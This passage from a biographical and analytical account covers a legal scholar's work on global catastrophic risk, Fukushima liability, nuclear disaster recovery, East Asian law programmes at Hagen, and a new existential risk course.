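A super-eruption or a nuclear war could also darken the sky and ruin harvests. Food that does not depend on sunlight would help in all three cases, so it may deserve more attention than studies of each danger alone would suggest. The scheme cannot determine how much more because, as Avin and colleagues acknowledge, that also depends on how likely each disaster is, how well a measure works and what it costs.

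The part of the paper on failed prevention is the least developed. The tables combine eight scenarios with the systems they damage and the ways they spread, but leave out human failures because these would split each scenario into too many cases. The tables therefore don't distinguish a pandemic that began with poor monitoring of animal diseases from one that began with a laboratory leak, though the two call for different policies. This limits their use for lawyers and policymakers, who can do more about human failures than about physical processes such as the spread of dust.

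Fukushima is the paper's example of such failures. The same Japanese authorities had promoted and supervised nuclear power, and staff moved between the regulator and the industry. Avin and colleagues conclude that this arrangement was bound to produce conflicts of interest and regulatory capture. These overlapping roles and staff moves are more direct evidence of capture than low insurance cover. The example also matches the subject of Weitzdörfer's 2016 talk, although the paper is the joint work of six authors.

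*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in early 2018, treats artificial intelligence as one danger among many. It lists accidents with advanced AI, and the use of AI as a weapon, among the "more speculative" scenarios, along with badly judged attempts to engineer the climate. Weaponised AI is one of the eight scenarios in its tables. A note in the 2024 reprint credits the paper with providing a framework for much of CSER's research.

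### A bibliography that updates itself

Filling in such a scheme requires finding the relevant research, which is scattered across many disciplines. A larger CSER project tried to make this easier with a "living bibliography" updated every month. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*. Weitzdörfer is the eighth of 24 authors and one of 19 people who had each assessed at least 500 publications.

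The team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for phrases such as "human extinction" and "global catastrophe". Volunteers read the titles and abstracts and marked each publication as relevant or irrelevant. To count as catastrophic, a risk had to involve roughly ten million deaths or more. By 31 August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 of the 12,635 publications found, and 2,313 of those assessed had been marked relevant by at least one person.

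The team then used these judgements to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. They trained it on 80 per cent of the assessed abstracts and tested it on the other 20 per cent. Users could choose how cautious it should be. The table shows the results for each setting, and the last column covers 2,758 publications that nobody had yet assessed.

| Setting | Share of relevant publications it found | Share of its selections that were relevant | Publications left for people to read |
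|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 |

The cautious setting saves more than half the reading and misses about one relevant publication in 25. These figures depend on human judgements of relevance, and people often disagreed. Of the 5,961 publications that at least two people had assessed, at least one person thought 1,722 were relevant, but a second person agreed about only 628 of them. The network was therefore trained on the judgements of people who did not share a clear idea of the field. Scopus also contains few books, so the search missed some well-known works, including Rees's own *Our Final Century*.

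Readers agreed more than average about publications on AI, biotechnology, climate change and a few other subjects. Shackelford and colleagues suggest that these subjects may be more typical of the field or pose bigger risks, but warn that their volunteers were not a random sample. The bibliography is useful for starting a literature search, but it is a poor measure of which dangers matter most.

### What counts as extreme

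Weitzdörfer's last book from these years, *Extremes* (2019), was for a general audience. He and Duncan Needham, an economic historian, convened the 2017 Darwin College lectures and edited the resulting essays. The college has organised a series of eight public lectures on a single theme every year since 1986. The essays are about political extremism, weather, probability, rowing alone across oceans, reporting from the war in Syria, national populism, long life, and the life and death of stars.

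Weitzdörfer alone signed the introduction, *On the Notion of ‘Extremes’*, although he speaks in it for both editors. He asks why extremes fascinate people, what they add to knowledge, and whether the present is an age of extremes. He thinks unusual cases are valuable because they can expose the faults in a theory. Nassim Nicholas Taleb's essay in the book gives an example from statistics, where forecasts based on past frequencies can fail badly when rare events matter most. Weitzdörfer adds that too much attention to rare events can distract people from what matters most of the time. He mentions computing only in a list of examples, which includes the search for outliers in machine learning.

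He mainly argues that nothing is extreme in itself. For example, 2016 was the warmest year since records began, but the Earth may have been 8°C warmer about 55.5 million years ago. He also advises readers to ask who calls something extreme and who benefits from the label.

He does not apply this to nuclear law, though it is relevant to TEPCO's claim that it was exempt from liability. Japan's instrumental earthquake records cover less than two centuries, so they leave out the tsunami of 869. Whether the disaster was exceptional depended on how far back one looked, and using only the shorter record would have helped TEPCO's claim.

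## Harvard and Hagen, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Weitzdörfer left Cambridge for the Harvard Kennedy School, where he spent a year as a Stanton Nuclear Security Junior Faculty Fellow. The foundation of Frank Stanton, a former president of the American broadcaster CBS, funds these fellowships at several universities and policy institutes to give younger scholars time to work on a question of nuclear policy. Weitzdörfer held his jointly with the Project on Managing the Atom and the International Security Program at the Belfer Center, the school's institute for science and international affairs.

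### Recovery after a nuclear disaster

He studied how a country recovers from a nuclear or radiological disaster, such as a reactor accident or the explosion of an ordinary bomb packed with radioactive material. In a profile for the Belfer Center Newsletter (2019–2020), Brilee Carey quotes his starting point: "every risk has a probability side and an impact side." Governments can reduce both the likelihood of a disaster and the harm it causes.

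If a country faces a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an accident costing 200 billion dollars, its expected loss is 200 million dollars a year. Halving either the probability or the cost would reduce that by 100 million. Reducing the cost has the added advantage that evacuation and decontamination plans are useful whatever caused the release. Weitzdörfer wanted governments to prepare for both "error and terror", and nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack with much confidence.

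He had in mind triage, evacuation, resettlement, decontamination and, where possible, return. He thought everyone would benefit if these measures happened faster. According to Carey, each year in which people could not return to the Fukushima area cost Japan another 10 billion dollars.

However, the authorities can let people return sooner only if they clean up faster or accept a higher dose of radiation. Japan allowed return where the expected dose was at most 20 millisieverts a year, which is also the average yearly limit that international guidelines recommend for radiation workers. Many parents thought this was too high for children. Policymakers who want people to return quickly therefore also have to decide what dose is acceptable, and for whom.

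Weitzdörfer told Carey that nuclear war would probably be the largest and most existential problem a policymaker could think of. His recovery measures would be much less useful in a nuclear war, because they depend on most of the country still working and being able to take in evacuees, which might not be the case after a large one.

### Should companies run nuclear plants?

Ten years after the Fukushima accident, Weitzdörfer, by then at Hagen, wrote an article with the nuclear researcher Denia Djokić for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to CSER's summary, most of the lessons people drew from the accident concerned safety culture and regulatory oversight. Weitzdörfer and Djokić argued that the decisions of TEPCO's executives were also a reason to re-examine the corporation, the legal form most often used to produce nuclear power.

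Ramseyer had already argued that companies have too little reason to prevent accidents that cost more than they own. Weitzdörfer mentioned this point only briefly in 2011, but ten years later he was questioning the corporate form.

State ownership, the obvious alternative, also has a poor record. The Chernobyl disaster happened at a plant run by the Soviet state, with no shareholders. A state that owns reactors also has to supervise them, and a similar combination of promoting and supervising nuclear power had weakened regulation in Japan before 2011. Higher compulsory insurance would make operators pay for more of the risk without changing who owns the plants. At his 2016 workshop, Weitzdörfer had already criticised the low level of cover.

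Weitzdörfer and the Danish disaster law scholar Kristian Lauta were editing a volume on the accident, *Fukushima and the Law*, for Cambridge University Press. Moritz Bälz, a professor of Japanese law in Frankfurt, had written a chapter comparing how the law sorted victims into categories after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and after the Japanese disaster of 11 March 2011. Bälz's *Schriftenverzeichnis/ List of Publications* (2022) listed the book as still forthcoming and expected that year. There is no clear sign that it has appeared since.

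### East Asian law at Hagen

Weitzdörfer became junior professor at Hagen on 1 September 2020 and took over its Department of Japanese Law. Hagen had offered Japanese law since 1990, and he told the university that few others anywhere had taught it for so long and that Europe had only a handful of professorships in the field. He also thought Germany could learn from Japan, which adopts some technologies earlier and has long experience of typhoons and tsunamis. He expected that extreme events would become more frequent worldwide and that other countries would therefore need legal and financial arrangements like Japan's to manage them.

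Much of Weitzdörfer's work at Hagen has been developing teaching programmes. The department already ran a continuing education programme in Japanese law, which it relaunched with new material in January 2024. He wanted to add Korean and Taiwanese programmes and then combine all three in a master's degree. According to the University of Hagen's *Expertise in Far-Eastern Law*, he spent part of a summer in Korea, where he had about fifteen appointments at nine universities and the Constitutional Court and recruited a dozen authors for the Korean course. In May 2024 he and a colleague, Leonard Kosub, held thirteen meetings in Taiwan and recruited a dozen contributors for the Taiwanese course.

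The programmes took longer than planned:

| Programme | Planned start | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations of Korean Law | 2024 | Registration opened for summer 2025; first 19 students began in winter 2025/26 |
| Foundations of Taiwanese Law | 2025 | In development |
| Combined master's in all three legal systems | 2025 | Not among the courses on offer |

The University of Hagen's *Department of East Asian Law* presents the Korean programme as the first university degree in Korean law outside East Asia. The university had earlier described the qualification as a certificate, so "degree" may overstate it. The first group of 19 is small, but few universities could fill that many places in such a narrow subject. Hagen can do so more easily because its students do not have to live nearby.

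Weitzdörfer also initiated a partnership between Hagen's law faculty and Dōshisha Law School in Kyoto, which took effect in June 2024. It provides for research visits, joint events, and exchanges of students and teaching materials. He used a separate grant to bring Byung-Jun Lee, a civil law scholar at Korea University, to Hagen as a visiting professor from January 2026 to January 2027. Lee's first lecture compared how Korean and German contract law dealt with the Covid-19 pandemic, a subject close to Weitzdörfer's work on law after disasters. The department changed its name from Japanese to East Asian Law on 1 February 2025 to reflect the new programmes.

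In mid-2026 the university still listed him as junior professor and head of the department. Junior professorships in Germany normally last up to six years, and he completed his sixth year on 31 August 2026. The university evidently expected him to stay longer, because at the end of July it named him as convener of a course that runs until February 2027.

### Why human extinction is possible

Weitzdörfer gave his inaugural lecture on 2 December 2022 at Hagen's Leipzig campus. Universität Leipzig's 2022 poster gives its title as *Japan und die existenziellen Herausforderungen der Menschheit* ("Japan and the existential challenges facing humanity"). He named pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons as dangers, and said that humanity could end up in an evolutionary dead end, as other species had. The University of Hagen's *Japan and the Global Threat* quotes him as saying, "There is no reason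 to assume that this should not apply to our species."

This argument shows that extinction is possible but gives little reason to expect it soon. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humans were typical, their chance of dying out would be about 1 in 10,000 per century. The actual risk may be lower, since humans live on every continent and can plan for disasters, or higher, since no other species has built nuclear weapons. The case for worrying about this century has to rest on such new dangers, which can't be judged from the history of other species.

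He then asked how Japan, with 1.6 per cent of the world's people, could raise or lower the risk. He contrasted its work on species conservation with its overfishing and pollution, and its innovative information technology with its potential to become a nuclear power. The nuclear example is the strongest, because Japan has the plutonium and the expertise to build nuclear weapons, and a decision to do so could lead its neighbours to expand their own arsenals. Overfishing does serious damage, but it seems unlikely to end humanity unless it contributes to a much wider collapse of food supplies.

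In the lecture, he also discussed whether his own discipline, Japanese studies, still matters when it concentrates on one country and the largest problems are global. His examples suggest that it does, because a treaty on fishing or nuclear weapons depends on how particular governments behave.

According to the university's report on the lecture, he had also worked at the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, on subjects including extreme risks. The report gives no title or dates for this work, and his biographies from CSER and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists do not list a post there. Rees, who directed his project at CSER, is a member of the House, so Weitzdörfer may have assisted him, but this is only a guess.

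He has remained a research affiliate of CSER since leaving Cambridge. He spoke at its 2022 conference on catastrophic risk and attended again in September 2024, when the newspaper Die Zeit and the radio broadcaster Deutschlandfunk interviewed him about existential risk. Journalists also consult him on Japanese law. In July 2024, for instance, the Allgemeine Zeitung asked him about pretrial detention in Japan.

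### Researchers imagine their own future

Weitzdörfer is the eleventh of 14 authors on *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (2023). The paper describes an exercise in which members of the community around CSER wrote stories about what might become of their field. Beard, Cooke and colleagues believed this was the first time the community had applied to itself the methods it recommends to others. The journal *Futures* published the paper in 2025.

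They used ParEvo, an online method in which a group writes branching stories together through a process resembling evolution. A facilitator supplies an opening, and each participant adds a short continuation. In each later round, every participant reads the results and chooses one to continue. Storylines that nobody continues end, while popular ones split into several versions.

For example, the opening might describe a research field with growing budgets. One participant writes that the field's main donor withdraws, and another that a government adopts its advice. If three people continue the first story and nobody continues the second, the group has three versions of a future without the donor. Participants can then judge how likely or desirable each ending is. Davies and colleagues (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, explain that one purpose is to make people consider how they would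 respond to such futures, either beforehand or once events are under way.

Beard and colleagues drew three main lessons for their field. It needs ways to resolve conflicts among its members. It should plan better for how its research might interact with an actual global risk, for instance if a catastrophe began while researchers were studying it. It should also think harder about what it wants to achieve and how to tell whether it is making progress.

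The exercise is better evidence of what worried the participants than of what will happen. They came from the community they were writing about, and people may continue a story because it is dramatic, even if they think it improbable. Conflict resolution is the easiest of the three lessons to act on, since an institution can appoint a mediator. Measuring progress is much harder, because success would often mean that a disaster did not happen, and it might not have happened anyway.

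### A course on existential risk

ParEvo is now part of a course that Weitzdörfer developed with Beard, with whom he had written about the debts of tsunami survivors. In October 2025 the Stiftung Innovation in der Hochschullehre, a German foundation for university teaching, announced the 143 projects it would support in its "Freiraum 2026" programme (*Stiftung fördert 143 Lehr-Projekte*, 2025). Weitzdörfer received 362,000 euros. The keywords listed for his project include storytelling, simulation games and an "open educational resource", meaning teaching material that others can use freely (*Freiraum 2026 Ausgewählte Projekte*, 2025).

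The University of Hagen's *Existential Risks to Humanity (Launch 2026)* set out a plan to start in April 2026, run for three years and hire up to three researchers. The university later moved the start to 12 October 2026. It describes the course as the world's first fully online postgraduate course on global catastrophic and existential risk that earns university credit. The course has 25 places and charges no fee, but students must be enrolled at Hagen and already hold a degree. If it fills those places in each of three years, the grant will come to about 4,800 euros per student, which is a lot unless the open material reaches many more people.

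The University of Hagen's 2026 syllabus, *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks to Humanity*, draws on about twenty disciplines, from philosophy and law to food systems science and astrophysics. Its premise is that environmental, technological and political dangers make each other worse. Students study past societal collapses, the psychology of ignoring threats, natural and engineered pandemics, extreme warming and cooling, famine, and the politics and law of global risks.

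They also ask why human extinction "might matter infinitely more" than other global catastrophes. The usual argument is that extinction would prevent all future generations from living, whereas survivors of a lesser disaster could rebuild. This could make extinction vastly worse, but not infinitely worse if humanity's future would have been finite anyway. The argument also depends on the disputed ethical view that it is bad if people who could have existed never do.

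The syllabus lists AI first among the dangers that have brought human survival into public debate, and one of its eight questions is whether advanced AI and autonomous systems could trigger or accelerate a global catastrophe. The 2018 classification that Weitzdörfer co-wrote still placed accidents with advanced AI among the more speculative scenarios. He appears to have made no detailed public statement of his own about the danger from AI. The poster for the inaugural lecture carried a picture he had made with the image generator DALL·E, called "Global disaster by Hiroshige" after the Japanese printmaker.

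Students meet the subject most directly in Intelligence Rising, a five-hour role-play planned for 10 January 2027. They play people and institutions with a stake in AI and have to deal with geopolitical crises and failures to cooperate. The reading list includes a paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and others on what can be learned from such games about races to develop AI. The ParEvo exercise takes half an hour a day from 28 November to 6 December 2026.

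Weitzdörfer had favoured this kind of teaching since his appointment, when he said that playing out practical questions of justice interested students more than traditional lessons on current law. A game can show why two governments that both want to avoid a disaster may still fail to cooperate. But the outcome also depends on its designers' assumptions, such as how quickly technology advances or how much players can learn about their rivals.

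The assessment strongly reflects this preference. The course is worth ten credits, which by European convention means 250 to 300 hours of work. Marks depend on what students write and say in the two simulations, which take less than ten hours of play and up to four hours of meetings. Each student has only one chance to pass. Confident speakers may therefore get higher marks than they deserve for their knowledge, and a written analysis of the decisions made in the games would test the reading more fairly.
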